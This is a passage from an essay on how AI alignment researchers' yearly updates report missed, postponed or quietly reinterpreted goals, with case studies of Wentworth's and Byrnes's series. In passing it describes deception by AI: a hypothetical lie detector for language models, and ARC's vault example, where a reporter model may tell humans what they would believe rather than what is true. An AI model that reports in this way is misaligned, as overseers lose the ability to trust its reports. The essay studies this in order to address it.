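# How yearly alignment research updates treat goals that were not met

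## What yearly updates promise and what can be checked

AI alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, especially systems that may one day outperform people at most tasks. When a present-day system misbehaves, its developers can usually switch it off, fix it and try again. Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of AI that might work like the human brain, argues in *My AGI safety research* (2025) that this stops being enough once people can no longer control such AI. He thinks that the outcome then depends on whether the AI has good motivations, and that nobody has yet invented techniques for instilling them. He notes that many of his colleagues are much more hopeful than he is.

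Alignment researchers do not agree on a method, and they work on many separate agendas. An agenda is a stated line of research with a goal and a reason to think that reaching it would help make advanced AI safe. Some agendas are close to mathematics or philosophy, while others consist of experiments on current models. *AI Risk Intro 2*, an introduction for newcomers, mostly sorts the work by why the people doing it believe it will help. How neural networks store facts, for example, is only a research topic until someone studying it adds such a reason, such as that the knowledge would let developers catch a deceptive system before they release it.

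Much of this work appears on web forums such as LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. Byrnes turned his fifteen-post introduction to the subject into a 200-page PDF after several people told him they wanted to cite it but could not put forum posts in a bibliography. The yearly update is also a public post, in which a researcher or institute reviews the past year's work and usually states plans. No journal or funder sets the format, so authors write for their own reasons. Byrnes thanks the institute that pays for his research and asks anyone who thinks he should spend the coming year differently to explain why. When an institute depends on donations, its donors can also learn from the review what their money paid for.

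Few people have kept a series of yearly updates going, though this is only an impression, as there seems to be no count for the whole field. *The Plan* (2025) describes John Wentworth's habit, begun in 2021, of writing one around the end of each year. Byrnes reviewed 2022, 2024 and 2025, and said in *My AGI safety research* (2024) that he guessed he had skipped a year. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published reviews or updates for 2017, 2018 and 2020. At least one reader also thought such series were rare, commenting under *The Plan* (2022), Wentworth's second instalment, that annual reflections by someone working full-time on an approach they feel optimistic about had been "sorely lacking".

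### Kinds of expectation

Readers of a single update can learn what its author did. With two updates, they can also compare what the author expected with what happened, provided the earlier one contained an expectation, meaning a checkable statement about what will be achieved, by when or with what probability. Some statements can be checked much more thoroughly than others. Suppose a researcher called Marsh is building a lie detector for language models, a small program that reads a model's internal activity and flags statements the model represents as false. In her December update, she makes five statements about the future.

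Marsh promised, "By the end of June I will release a detector that catches nine out of ten planted lies in a small open model." This is a dated deliverable, so anyone can look for the release on the first of July and run the detector. It is also an outcome goal, which is a goal defined by a result, such as a working algorithm by a given date. The figure matters as much as the date. If Marsh had promised only "a working detector", she and her readers could argue at length about what counts as working.

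Marsh writes, "I give it a 60 percent chance that the method will work on the largest open models by next December." If the method fails there, that does not show she was wrong, because she gave failure a 40 percent chance. A single outcome is weak evidence of whether a probability was accurate, unless the author put it near zero or near certainty. Readers need several forecasts to judge her accuracy. About six of every ten things to which she gives 60 percent should happen, but a yearly post rarely contains ten such forecasts.

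Marsh estimates that "a detector that developers can rely on is about eight years away." Nobody can settle that estimate until the time is up, but readers can compare it with her next update. A year later, the remaining time should be seven years. If she again puts it at eight, the expected date has slipped by a year, whether or not she mentions it. Because both figures come from her own sense of the pace of the work, this comparison can reveal inconsistency but would miss estimates that are consistently too optimistic.

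Marsh predicts that "within five years most people who study the insides of neural networks will agree on a definition of deception." Predictions about the whole field are hard to score. Marsh has little control over the outcome, so the prediction could come true even if her own project fails, and could prove wrong even if it succeeds. Someone also has to decide who "most people" are and when they agree. That is often Marsh, who may be quick to recognise her own view in other people's papers.

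"I will spend the year studying how models represent false statements" is an activity goal, meaning that it specifies only the work to be done. Marsh can miss it only by doing something else. Such a goal is reasonable when nobody knows what results the work could produce, but if she meets it, readers learn how she spent her time and hardly anything about whether the agenda is working.

Real posts mix these kinds of statement. In *The Plan* (2021), Wentworth gave a probability, a dated deliverable, a duration and a prediction about the field. Byrnes's plan for 2026, to "solve (or make progress towards solving)" the alignment problem for brain-like AI, combines an outcome goal with an activity goal in parentheses. "I will", "I expect to" and "I hope to" also commit an author to different degrees, so a reader checking the record has to decide how to treat each of them before looking at the results.

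### What an author can do with a miss

By the end of June, Marsh's detector catches 55 percent of the planted lies, not much better than a coin flip, and she does not release it. She can handle this in one of five ways in her next update.

- Report the miss. "I said I would release a detector by June that caught nine lies in ten. Mine catches 55 in a hundred and I have not released it."
- Move the date. "The detector will now come out next spring."
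- Revise the goal openly. "I promised nine in ten by June and got 55 in a hundred. Planted lies turned out to be a poor test, for the following reason, so I am replacing the target with this one."
- Reinterpret the goal. "The aim this year was to learn whether planted lies make a good test. They don't, so the year was a success."
- Omit it. She describes her other experiments and never mentions the detector.

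Open revision means changing a goal while stating the old one, what happened to it and why it changed. Goal reinterpretation means judging past work by a different goal from the one stated beforehand, without saying that the goal has changed. A reader who missed last year's post would wrongly think from Marsh's sentence that she had set out to learn whether planted lies make a good test. The sentence may still be true, and the lesson may be worth more than the detector would have been.

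Postponing a goal is different from dropping it, and one postponement is normal in any research. Readers should still count postponements, because a goal whose deadline keeps moving never becomes overdue.

It is hard to tell from a single post why a goal was omitted. Marsh may have run out of space, or she may return to the detector in a year. If she has stopped for good and never says so, that is silent abandonment, which means ending work on an agenda or stated goal with no public statement that it ended or why. The alternative is a closing report, also called a post-mortem, which publicly explains why an agenda was stopped and what was learned. Readers will not notice that a closing report is missing unless they already know which agenda to ask about. They therefore need a starting list, meaning a list of agendas fixed at an early date and followed whether or not their authors kept posting.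 Such a list matters in practice because alignment agendas change quickly. Gavin, in *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety*, recalled that the live agendas had "changed completely" in the five years since he entered the field. Nobody could tell from a survey of today's live agendas which of the earlier ones ended with an explanation.

### Telling a revision from a reinterpretation

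Many psychologists now preregister their studies, writing down their hypotheses and methods before they collect or analyse the data. *Best Laid Plans* (Willroth and Atherton, 2024) defines a deviation as any discrepancy between what researchers said they would do and what they did in the final article. It cites a check by Claesen and colleagues of 27 preregistered studies in the journal *Psychological Science*, 25 of which departed from the plan in some way. More than a third of those 25 disclosed no departure at all. Most of the explanations were mundane, such as a change suggested by reviewers, a typing error in the plan, or a detail that had seemed too small to mention. An undisclosed change is therefore poor evidence of an intention to hide something. Such changes are also common even among researchers with a registered plan and peer reviewers, and the author of a yearly update has neither.

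Four questions carry over to yearly updates.

An update can quote the original wording of an earlier goal, link to it, or paraphrase it. Readers can compare a quotation with the new wording in seconds, but with a bare link they have to find the wording themselves. A paraphrase is the weakest of the three because it may have changed the goal.

Does the author state what became of the old goal? "We have since moved on" is not a result. "55 in a hundred" is.

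Readers need to know whether an author announced a change before knowing the result. *Multi-Stage Registration*, an essay proposing a different system of preregistration, describes an imaginary researcher called Reggie who collects extra participants and removes some data before running his analysis, then reports everything honestly afterwards. His readers still have to trust his account of the order of events. Forum posts carry dates, which make the order easier to check, but authors can edit the posts later. Byrnes addresses this in his introductory series by keeping a changelog at the bottom of every post.

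A new goal may be easier or harder to fail than the one it replaces. Methodologists use the term "severity" for roughly how likely a claim is to fail a test if the claim is false. *When and How to Deviate From a Preregistration* (2024) argues that deviating from a plan can make a test more or less severe. It can also make the conclusion more valid, for instance when an untested assumption behind the plan turns out to be false.

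Marsh's claim that her aim was to learn whether planted lies make a good test is reinterpretation on all four questions. She does not quote or link to last December's promise, and she leaves out the 55 percent. She first states the new aim after seeing the detector fail, and any outcome would have met it, since a detector that worked would also have taught her something about planted lies.

Suppose instead that she had posted in March, before running the detector. She quotes her promise and says that she has not tested it. She has noticed that planted lies tend to be stiffly phrased, so a detector could score well just by picking up on style. She therefore replaces the target with a new one, which is to catch, by September, eight in ten of the lies that a model tells unprompted. The percentage is lower, but the new goal is harder to reach because the detector can no longer use phrasing to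 find the lies. This change is reasonable, and few readers would object to it.

Many real cases will fall in between. If Marsh quotes the promise and gives the 55 percent, but changes her target only in December and picks an easier one, she has still revised openly, because readers have what they need to judge her. They may reasonably give her less credit for meeting the easier target than for meeting the original. The answers to the first two questions mostly determine whether a revision was open, and timing and difficulty affect how much the new goal is worth.

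### Why goals change

None of this counts against changing a goal, which Wentworth (2022) defends in *Plans Are Predictions, Not Optimization Targets* with an example from electronics. A student who wants to become a doctor can follow a known series of steps. Someone who wanted to build a solid-state amplifier in 1940 could not, because nobody had built one. The existing theories did not work, and the first concrete plans failed because of assumptions nobody had noticed. Wentworth's advice in such cases is to look for robust bottlenecks, subproblems that stand in the way of many different plans, and to work on those. For the amplifier, he suggests learning to build prototypes quickly and finding ways to see the fields and charges inside a material. That work stays useful if one plan fails. He treats the plan itself as a forecast of how things will probably go, and in *The Plan* (2023) he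 repeated that he was "not really optimizing to make the plan happen".

Wentworth can name a robust bottleneck of 1940 more easily now than he could have then, because he knows that high-purity silicon and the surfaces between materials turned out to matter. He does offer one test that works in the present, which is that researchers on different agendas should converge on a bottleneck if it is real. Still, the general point seems right. When nobody knows how to reach the larger goal, an author who sticks to last year's goal after its premise has failed is wasting a year to make the record look consistent.

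Even under this argument, an author is still accountable for the plan as first written. If a plan is a prediction, it can be wrong, and readers can score it as wrong even when the author was right to abandon it. A bottleneck also usually comes without a date. "Understand how models represent falsehood" may be the better thing for Marsh to work on, but it is close to an activity goal, and she would need to add something more specific before anyone could tell her that it was going badly.

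Admitting a change may also harm authors less than they fear. Willroth and Atherton asked journal editors how a deviation would affect their view of a manuscript, on a scale from 1 (a significant negative effect) to 5 (a significant positive one). A deviation that the researchers reported and explained scored 3.3 on average, slightly better than neutral, while one that emerged only in peer review scored 1.3. Only 34 of the 170 invited editors took part, and they were judging imaginary papers. Readers of a forum post may be more or less forgiving. But Willroth and Atherton also report that some researchers avoid preregistration altogether because they believe it forbids any deviation. If readers of yearly updates treat each changed goal as a failure, researchers will probably respond in a similar way, with fewer dated deliverables and more promises to spend the year studying a question.

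## Two series of updates checked against their earlier words

In his first post, Wentworth made several forecasts that an outside reader can check, and his later posts show how he handled each one. Nearly all the forecasts depend on one idea, natural abstraction.

### Natural abstraction and the gap between theory and practice

A natural abstraction is a summary that very different minds would arrive at because of how the world works, whatever their design. Wentworth explains the idea with a box of gas in the 2025 instalment of *The Plan*. The molecules collide constantly, and each collision multiplies an observer's uncertainty about their speeds, so the observer soon can't say anything useful about any one molecule. The total energy, the number of molecules and the size of the box stay the same, and every prediction anyone can still make about the gas's motion can be made from those three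 numbers. A human, an alien and a superintelligent machine would all arrive at this summary, because chaos has made all other information useless for prediction.

Wentworth bets that "tree", "car" and perhaps "human values" resemble the energy of a gas in this respect. If so, an AI trained on our world would have internal concepts that roughly match ours, and developers who could find and translate those concepts could see what the AI was representing. In the 2023 instalment of *The Plan*, he hopes that they could also pick a good goal from among the concepts and write it into the AI, which he calls retargeting the search. But no conservation law applies to trees, so the theory has to explain what makes a summary natural when nothing is perfectly conserved.

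Since 2023, Wentworth and his collaborator David Lorell have used a construction called a natural latent. When a system is divided into chunks, such as the left and right halves of the box, a summary S is a natural latent if it meets two conditions.

- Mediation: once you know S, the left half tells you nothing more about the right half. In symbols, P(left, right | S) = P(left | S) × P(right | S).
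- Redundancy: you can work out S, at least approximately, from either half alone.

Temperature meets both conditions. A full list of the speeds in the left half fails redundancy, because nobody could reconstruct it from the right half. The label "this is a gas" fails mediation, because the halves also share a temperature that the label leaves out.

A definition like this does not give anyone a program that finds the concept "tree" in a real neural network. Wentworth calls the gap between such a definition and a working program the theory-practice gap. In the first instalment of *The Plan*, he expected most of the work to go into crossing it. He also thought that crossing it would be very hard only the first few times, much as engineers found new solid-state devices easier to invent once one transistor worked. He wanted this work to produce a "thermometer of abstraction", an instrument that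 could measure the abstractions in any system and report them in a standard form.

### The forecasts of 2021

In that first post, *The Plan*, Wentworth gave his plan a better than even chance of working before anyone built artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. His median guess was that AGI was ten to fifteen years away.

He also expected that within about five years, or by around the end of 2026, alignment researchers would have a paradigm, meaning a general roadmap and toolset. At the time, they did not know which questions to ask or which tools would answer them. At the very least, he expected to have a workable paradigm himself, though whether anyone else would adopt it was "a more open question".

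For his nearest deadline, the first half of 2022, he wrote that he would "actually expect/hope" to have efficient algorithms for extracting abstractions ready to demonstrate. Engineers would then apply them to interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, while he worked mainly on selection theorems. These are results about the internal structures that evolution or training tends to produce. He wanted to know, for instance, why both organisms and trained networks so often divide into modules. He expected selection theorems to get him most of the way to the goal.

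### 2022: one miss and a private estimate

A year later, in the second instalment of *The Plan*, Wentworth asked how the plan was going and answered, "Pretty well!" Further down, he wrote that he had hoped to have the algorithms six months earlier, "and that basically didn't happen".

He and a colleague had tried to calculate natural abstractions in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules, and mostly failed. He had also tried to calculate "local" abstractions in an image-generating network, which "worked quite well". Most of the missing time had gone to attending conferences and workshops, training new researchers, and writing introductory arguments. He had accepted nearly every conference and workshop invitation in the first half of the year, which he called a mistake.

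This is a good report of a missed goal, with the old goal, the result and an explanation that doesn't flatter the author. The wording of the goal did change slightly. Wentworth now described it as computing abstractions "in simulated environments", while the 2021 sentence had no such limit and suggested real networks. The change doesn't affect the verdict, since he missed the narrower goal too, and he didn't set a new date.

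Wentworth based "Pretty well!" on a different comparison. He disclosed that he had privately expected the whole plan to take about eight years, three for the core concepts and five for crossing the theory-practice gap. Progress seemed in line with that estimate or slightly ahead of it, so about seven years remained. But readers first saw the estimate when he used it to assess a good year, and they could not know whether he would have published it after a bad one. He did label the estimate as private and restate his public odds beside it, so readers could tell the two apart.

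The breakdown also weakens the good news. Theory had gone considerably faster than Wentworth expected and practice "mildly slower", but he had allotted more of the eight years to practice. He noted that this pattern can be a sign of theory losing touch with reality, though he wrote that he was not too worried yet.

In the same post he changed his medium-term aim. In 2021 his only target had been ambitious value learning, which means building an AI that learns human values correctly and optimises for them. He kept that as the main long-term target, but no longer assumed it was the right one for the first superhuman AI. He had mostly ignored corrigibility, the property of accepting correction from overseers, because he doubted it was a coherent concept. A conversation with Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, changed his mind. If people value being able to correct an AI, then anyone trying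 to specify human values has to solve the mathematics of corrigibility anyway. Wentworth went back to MIRI's old work on the subject and found the negative results weak. He wrote that his earlier reasons for ignoring corrigibility "were wrong", though he was still not sure the concept would hold up. He planned to choose a medium-term target empirically, whether human values, corrigibility or something else, according to which of them an AI's internal concepts can express.

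He revised the goal openly, stating the old goal, the new one and the argument for the change. The new goal is also somewhat easier, because a researcher who can choose among several targets is less likely to fail than one who must reach a particular target. But he made the change long before any result was due, and it didn't alter his daily work.

Finally, he made a new forecast, giving a 40 percent chance that the field would move towards "primarily working on decoding the internal language of neural nets" within one to two years. That period would end between December 2023 and December 2024. He thought researchers were already converging on the problem of abstraction from several directions.

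### 2023: a restatement without scores

Wentworth used the 2023 instalment of *The Plan* to explain the whole plan again. It is by far the longest of the five posts and probably the best place to learn what he is trying to do, but it covers the year's progress in only a few paragraphs at the end. He did not return to the better-than-even odds, the eight-year estimate or the 40 percent forecast, although the shorter end of that forecast's period had just arrived.

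The 2023 post also leaves out two next steps from 2022. He had finished a proof of what he called the maxent form of natural abstractions, a way of writing them that uses the mathematics of maximum entropy. He intended to publish it as a paper and implement the algorithms that followed from it. He presumably dropped both plans because natural latents, which he presented as an improvement on the earlier models, had made them obsolete. That would be a good reason, and the post could have given it in one sentence.

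He handled selection theorems better, giving his old view, his new view and how sure he was of it in three sentences. He wrote that he had "previously framed" part of the plan in those terms and now thought that singular learning theory had the right picture, though he was not convinced its practitioners had all the right definitions. Singular learning theory is a branch of mathematics that relates what a network learns to the geometry of its possible settings.

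The post also contains a new, conditional expectation. Wentworth and Lorell had spent a couple of months trying out their theory on an image generator, and if that succeeded, they would probably turn it into a simple product and get "some proper market feedback". Wentworth had raised a similar idea in a grant application. *Trying to understand John Wentworth's research agenda*, a published conversation about that application, opens with the evaluator's paraphrase of his request, which includes possibly releasing products to test his hypotheses.

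### 2024: a failed product and lower odds

The product was an image editor. Users would change natural latents inside a standard image-generating network, and if the theory was right, those latents would match human concepts well enough that the edits felt natural. Wentworth and Lorell spent three to four months on it, taking the easiest and crudest option at every step. They hoped it might simply work, and that if it did not, they would at least learn something useful.

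At the end of 2024 Wentworth reported that the project had not worked very well. More importantly, he wrote, they had not got much useful feedback either, and both of them now considered the project "a pretty major mistake". He had said in advance that a useful lesson would be the second-best outcome, and he did not claim one afterwards, though researchers often do when a project fails. No other missed goal in the series is reported as fully.

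One reader noticed an apparent conflict with 2022, when Wentworth had written that an experiment on an image network "worked quite well". He replied that the earlier experiment had used a small network trained on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and that the two experiments had succeeded to about the same degree, but the bar was "just quite a lot higher this time around". In 2024 the aim was to do things like move one person's head, whereas in 2022 moving anything in any natural way had been enough.

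Judging the 2024 results by a stricter standard is reasonable, but it changes how to interpret the 2022 verdict. Readers of the 2022 update could not have known how little "quite well" required, and found out from a comment two years later. If Wentworth had written down beforehand what would count as success, the two experiments would have been comparable from the start.

The same reader asked whether crossing the theory-practice gap since 2022 had been harder than Wentworth expected. "It's been pretty on-par," he answered. He may well have expected the image editor to fail, since he had described quick success as unlikely. But an unpublished expectation can be said to fit a lot of failure, so readers can check his answer only against a published one.

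The most important change concerned the whole plan. Much of Wentworth's optimism had come from the hope that the field would soon acquire a paradigm and speed up. He had now "largely given up" on that hope, and he put the probability of a good outcome at "definitely below 50%". He thus revised two forecasts from 2021 and gave his reason, two years before the five-year forecast fell due. He did not mention his 2022 forecast, whose period was just ending, but giving up on the paradigm more or less implies that it failed. He had given that forecast a 40 percent chance of coming true, so its failure is weak evidence about his judgment.

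Wentworth's fallback expectation in 2021 was that he would have a workable paradigm himself, even if the field did not. He gave up on the field reaching one, but he has neither claimed to have his own nor withdrawn the expectation.

He also in effect replaced the eight-year estimate with a different measure. Earlier in 2024, he and Lorell had worked out that they would need to be three to four times as productive "to feel like we were basically on track". Wentworth thought this gain was plausible because working with Lorell had already roughly tripled his own output. Taken literally, the new measure means that at their existing pace the work would take three to four times as long as they had. One reader assumed they had about ten years, which would put completion thirty to forty years away. The eight-year estimate, counted down from the end of 2021, would have left five. The comparison is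 rough, because the older estimate may have assumed more help from other researchers, but including it would have helped readers who remembered "now down to 7".

He wrote that the update was less dire than it sounded, because their results went far beyond what he would have expected in 2020 from only two people. This is the second time in the series that he offset bad news by citing an expectation that readers could not check.

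### 2025: the next foothold

In the 2025 instalment of *The Plan*, Wentworth calls natural latents a major foothold on the core problem, and arguably the only rigorous one so far. The main focus is now to "figure out the next foothold", a search he describes as wide open and very exploratory.

Wentworth divides the remaining work into two routes. One starts from physical systems, like the gas, and asks which summaries suit them. Natural latents already explain a good deal about which information travels through a system, but not how best to represent it or what laws connect the summaries. The other starts from trained networks. If researchers knew how the structure of the environment gets into a network, they could look inside one to learn which abstractions exist in the world. Singular learning theory belongs to this route, and he now thinks that it, or something like it, is probably necessary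 but does not answer the main question.

One reader thought even that was too generous. Singular learning theory in its basic form describes a learner that compares every possible setting of the network, but real networks change in small steps from their current setting. If a solution has 1,000 parts that are useless until all of them are in place, such a network needs on the order of e^(1000c) steps to find it, for some constant c, which is no better than chance. If the network can learn the same solution in useful pieces of at most 50 parts, the number falls to around e^(50c). The reader said they had not worked this out rigorously. If the argument is right, the replacement for selection theorems also lacks an important part.

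The 2025 post describes open problems clearly and specifically, but it has large gaps as a review of the previous year's plans. It doesn't mention the productivity gain or the odds of success. At the end of 2024, Wentworth and Lorell were working on a new project with an image generator, about which they "might write more in the future". They had also spent several weeks applying natural latents to fluid mechanics, hoping for a simulator that would make existing ones obsolete, and had nothing notable to show yet. The 2025 post mentions neither project. Wentworth's quick outline of the 2023 plan, at the start of the post, covers feedback from physical systems but leaves out the product that would have brought feedback from a market.

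None of these omissions breaks a promise. "Might write more" is not a commitment, and one year's silence is too short to count as abandonment. Wentworth also says plainly that the focus has shifted. But his latest answer on whether he is on track is from 2024, and one commenter asked directly how his view of the time left had changed. If the next update comes at the usual time, it will appear around when the five-year forecast falls due.

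The table collects the main expectations. "Omitted" means only that the later posts do not return to the item.

| Expectation | When stated, and for when | Later wording | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better than even odds of success in time | 2021, no date | 2024: "definitely below 50%"; absent in 2025 | Revised openly, then omitted |
| A paradigm for the field | 2021, within about five years | 2022: coming together "somewhat faster than expected"; 2024: hope "largely given up" | Miss reported early |
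| At least a workable paradigm of his own | 2021, within about five years | None | Omitted, not yet due |
| Efficient abstraction algorithms | 2021, first half of 2022 | 2022: "basically didn't happen" | Miss reported, no new date |
| Selection theorems as the next big step | 2021, no date | 2023: singular learning theory probably has the right picture | Revised openly |
| Ambitious value learning as the target | 2021, no date | 2022: still the long-term target, but one of several candidates for the medium term | Revised openly |
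| Whole plan done in eight years | Private in 2021, published in 2022 with seven left | 2024: a 3–4x productivity gain needed | Replaced without comparison |
| Field converges on decoding networks, 40% | 2022, within one to two years | 2024: hope for a paradigm given up, figure not mentioned | Answered indirectly |
| Paper and algorithms from the maxent form | 2022, next steps | 2023: natural latents instead | Omitted |
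| A simple image product if tests succeed | 2023, no date | 2024: "a pretty major mistake" | Miss reported |
| 3–4x productivity gain | 2024, no date | None | Omitted |
| New image-generator project | 2024, under way | None | Omitted |
| Fluid simulator | 2024, nothing notable yet | None | Omitted |

Wentworth reported the two failures that had taken up the most work, and he lowered his headline odds without being pressed. Most of the omissions concern intermediate steps and measures of pace. This record is better than a count of the last column suggests, although a reader would need the measures of pace to tell whether the plan is still feasible.

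### What critics made of the mathematics

The table relies on Wentworth's own account of his theory, which Nate Soares of MIRI did not take at face value. Soares had pursued the same idea some years before and wanted it to work. In 2022 he questioned Wentworth at length about the mathematics, including throughout a journey of about 36 hours, and he published his criticism the following year.

One of the theorems he examined concerns an infinite list of variables X₁, X₂, X₃, .... A process repeatedly picks one variable at random and redraws its value given all the others. F is the most detailed summary of the list that this process never changes, just as collisions never change the total energy of a gas. According to the theorem, if you know F, variables far enough along the list give you almost no further information about any fact f about the system that contains a finite amount of information.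 Formally, the mutual information between f and the variables from position k onwards, given F, goes to zero as k grows.

Soares did not doubt the theorem, but it requires an infinite list, and he had hoped to learn what makes "window" a natural concept. "There are only finitely many windows!" he told Wentworth. He also constructed an example in which the infinite case is not the limit of larger and larger finite ones, so the theorem does not hold even approximately for a very long list.

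Soares had a different complaint about another result, a generalised form of the Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem from statistics. It shows that if a small summary contains all the information in the data about some underlying quantity, then the probabilities must take a certain simple form. Soares objected that the theorem assumes the small summary exists, when its existence was what needed explaining. Wentworth agreed during the conversation that this was "a great big gap in the current theorems" and that he had not paid enough attention to it.

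Soares thought that Wentworth had good intuitions and was asking the right questions, but regularly claimed more for his technical results than they supported. Another researcher, who had asked Wentworth about his progress every month or two, disagreed about the overselling because Wentworth had always told him the mathematics was not yet robust. Wentworth replied that Soares had caught him when his estimate of how widely his mathematics applied was at a peak. He said he had "definitely underestimated" how hard it would be to extend the results to finite cases, though he doubted that this explained the whole disagreement.

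By Soares's account, the conversations took place more than a year before he and Wentworth discussed them in public, and therefore before the December 2022 instalment of *The Plan*. In that update, Wentworth reported that theory was moving considerably faster than expected and did not mention the trouble with finite cases. A year later, in the next instalment, he listed among the advantages of natural latents that they need no infinite systems and work well with approximation. By the end of 2024 he was describing poor handling of approximation as the biggest problem with his earlier mathematics. Readers of the series alone therefore learned about the problem after he had solved it. He may not have seen how serious it was in 2022, as his reply to Soares suggests, and solving it within about a year is real progress. But it means he did not yet know how much theory was left when he reported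 that it was moving faster than expected.

Later readers have mostly asked to see the work applied to real systems. One had "a hard time connecting John's work to anything real" and wanted to see it identify the abstractions in an actual language model such as GPT-2. Wentworth thinks language models are the wrong place to begin, because he cares about physical things, like dogs and people, and finds it easier to connect patterns in pixels to the physical world than patterns in words. Several readers were unconvinced and argued that text is cleaner than images and that the general laws of how networks learn should look much the same in both. Wentworth's position is defensible, but it makes the lack of news about the second image-generator project a more serious omission, since he has said that image networks are where the theory should be tested against reality.

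One commenter on the 2025 update compared the work with the previous year's productivity figure and wrote that he did not see much progress relative to how close Wentworth believed he was. He thought Wentworth was jumping from a few examples to a general theory when he should have been studying particular concepts in detail. A second commenter guessed that at least 10,000 existing contributions had advanced the understanding of concepts as much as Wentworth's work. The first objected that this was far too harsh and ranked Wentworth third among all thinkers on the philosophy of alignment. When informed readers disagree this much about the same work, an author's feeling that theory is going well is not strong evidence of progress, and a working demonstration would be much stronger evidence.

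### Byrnes's reviews, and outcome goals against activity goals

Byrnes has set himself fewer goals that he could miss. He skipped a year, so he did not review his 2023 plans when that year ended. He posted his 2024 review, *My AGI safety research*, on the last day of that year. In its opening summary, he expected to start 2025 with "some bigger-picture thinking" about safe and beneficial AGI and eventually return to reverse-engineering human social instincts, which means working out how the brain produces drives such as compassion.

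These are activity goals, and anyone can check them against what he published. In January 2025 Byrnes posted an argument about economists' view of AGI, a long essay on heritability, and a review of the debate over the "sharp left turn", the idea that an AI's abilities might suddenly outgrow whatever kept it safe. The first and third fit the plan. At the end of the year, he explained that the heritability essay was a week's detour after he read a book over the winter break.

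In the 2025 review, also called *My AGI safety research*, he wrote that his plan had been to apply what he knew of neuroscience directly to the alignment problem, "and that's what I did". That description is more specific than the "bigger-picture thinking" of the earlier summary, but his work that year fits both. He also kept to the part of the plan about social instincts, publishing three posts on them.

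The year looks different when measured by results. Byrnes compared it to wading through waist-deep mud. He has two general ideas for aligning brain-like AI, and by the end of 2025 he thought both had severe problems that might be unsolvable.

- Developers could plant good desires in the AI directly. But the AI goes on learning and forming new concepts, and a desire that was safe when they planted it may come to mean something else.
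- They could base the AI's reward function, the part of the program that scores its behaviour and so shapes what it comes to want, on human social instincts. Byrnes's biggest worry is that these instincts may only produce good behaviour in someone who thinks at human speed and lives among people of roughly equal power.

He wrote that he had no better ideas. But his list of things he had learned grew long over the year, and he considered himself to be in "a noticeably different part of the mud".

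Byrnes met his plan for 2025 in a year that left him doubtful about both of his approaches, while Wentworth missed his 2022 deadline in a year that he thought had gone well. Much of the difference comes from how they worded their goals. If Byrnes had promised to publish, by December, a reward function to which he had no severe objection, the same work would have clearly missed the goal. If Wentworth had promised only to spend the first half of 2022 working on abstraction algorithms, his two experiments would have partly met it.

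Wentworth would not have fully met the activity goal either, because conferences and teaching took much of the time. Activity goals can therefore show whether an author did the work, and in Wentworth's case the shortfall in work partly explains the missing algorithms. But ranking the two researchers by fewest misses would put Byrnes first, mainly because he set so few goals that he could miss.

Byrnes has a good reason for choosing such goals. In a footnote he contrasts alignment with neuroscience, where researchers have plenty of experimental evidence and know that each question has an answer. Nobody has built brain-like AGI, so there is little to experiment on, and a safe design may not exist. A target date for finding one would therefore mean little.

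He also reported, in a few sentences, an unmet goal that no reader could have noticed. He had written two posts on his disagreements with other alignment researchers and planned a third on multipolar scenarios, in which many AGIs of similar power coexist. He ended up with "a bunch of notes but much lingering confusion". By then he also thought it more likely that a single AI would dominate, which would make the subject moot, so he gave up for the time being, apologised and linked to a comment containing one of the ideas. Elsewhere in the review he pointed to a correction of one of his 2024 posts, and said he was not sure he still stood by everything in a post he had published that same year.

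Byrnes plans to solve the alignment problem for brain-like AI in 2026, or make progress towards solving it, but he would also accept a proof that no solution exists, or progress towards one. Almost any serious year of work would achieve one of these four outcomes. But he adds in *My AGI safety research* that this would include "pseudocode for reward functions and training environments", meaning an outline of the program that a developer could turn into working code. He also hopes to directly address what an AGI with something like human social instincts would actually do. At the end of 2025, his answer was "Sorry, I don't know yet!" Readers can check whether his next review includes the pseudocode and an answer to this question.

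## How a goal is redefined after the result is known

Byrnes worded his goal for 2026 broadly before the year began, so he will find it hard to miss. An author who misses a narrow goal can gain the same leeway by changing the goal afterwards. Authors commonly do this in four ways, some much harder to notice than others.

### Four ways to change a goal

Marsh promised a lie detector that would catch 90 in 100 planted lies, but it caught only 55. She could replace the goal by writing, a year after her first December post, that her project was to map where a model stores facts about people. A reader would need only the first post to catch this, because that post was about a lie detector.

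She could instead move to a subproblem. She now writes that any lie detector, like several other safety methods, will depend on knowing how models represent uncertainty, so she is working on that. This change is harder to notice because she still mentions the detector as the reason for the work. It is also often the right thing to do, and Wentworth recommends it when he tells researchers to look for robust bottlenecks. Readers need to know the steps that lead from the subproblem back to the detector, and to check in later updates whether anybody is working on them, because if nobody is, the subproblem has become the goal.

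Changing the baseline keeps the target the same but changes what the result is compared with. Marsh's first attempt caught 51 lies in a hundred, so catching 55 is an improvement. It is also 35 fewer than the 90 she promised, and 5 fewer than a colleague catches by flagging every sentence longer than twenty words. All three comparisons are accurate. Readers need to know which one she chose beforehand or, if she chose none, how well the simplest method does the same job. Wentworth compared his 2024 results with what he would have expected in 2020, a comparison only he could make.

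Finally, an author can change the threshold for success. In December she might call a lie detector "working" if it catches nine lies in ten, and a year later if it only beats chance. Authors also raise the threshold, as Wentworth did between his two experiments on image networks. That can obscure the record just as much, because a method that has stopped improving then looks like one facing a harder test. Readers can't detect either change unless the author wrote down a threshold before running the experiment.

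### The Alignment Research Center and the hidden diamond

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is a small organisation that works mainly on the theory of alignment. In December 2021 it published its first technical report, *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), about a problem it called central to alignment. The report explains the problem with an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. Part of the AI, the predictor, works out what a camera will show after any sequence of actions, and the AI picks a sequence whose predicted video looks good to people. Some sequences keep the diamond safe, but others let a thief replace it with a fake that looks the same on video. The predictor must represent the theft somehow, since it correctly forecasts the resulting video. The problem is to train another part, the reporter, to reveal what the predictor knows when someone asks whether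 the diamond is still there.

The obvious method, training the reporter on easy cases in which people are sure of the answer, cannot distinguish between two very different reporters. A direct translator, which puts the predictor's knowledge into human terms, would get all of these cases right, but so would a human simulator, which reports what a person watching the video would believe. Their answers differ only when the person is fooled, and people cannot supply correct training answers for those cases.

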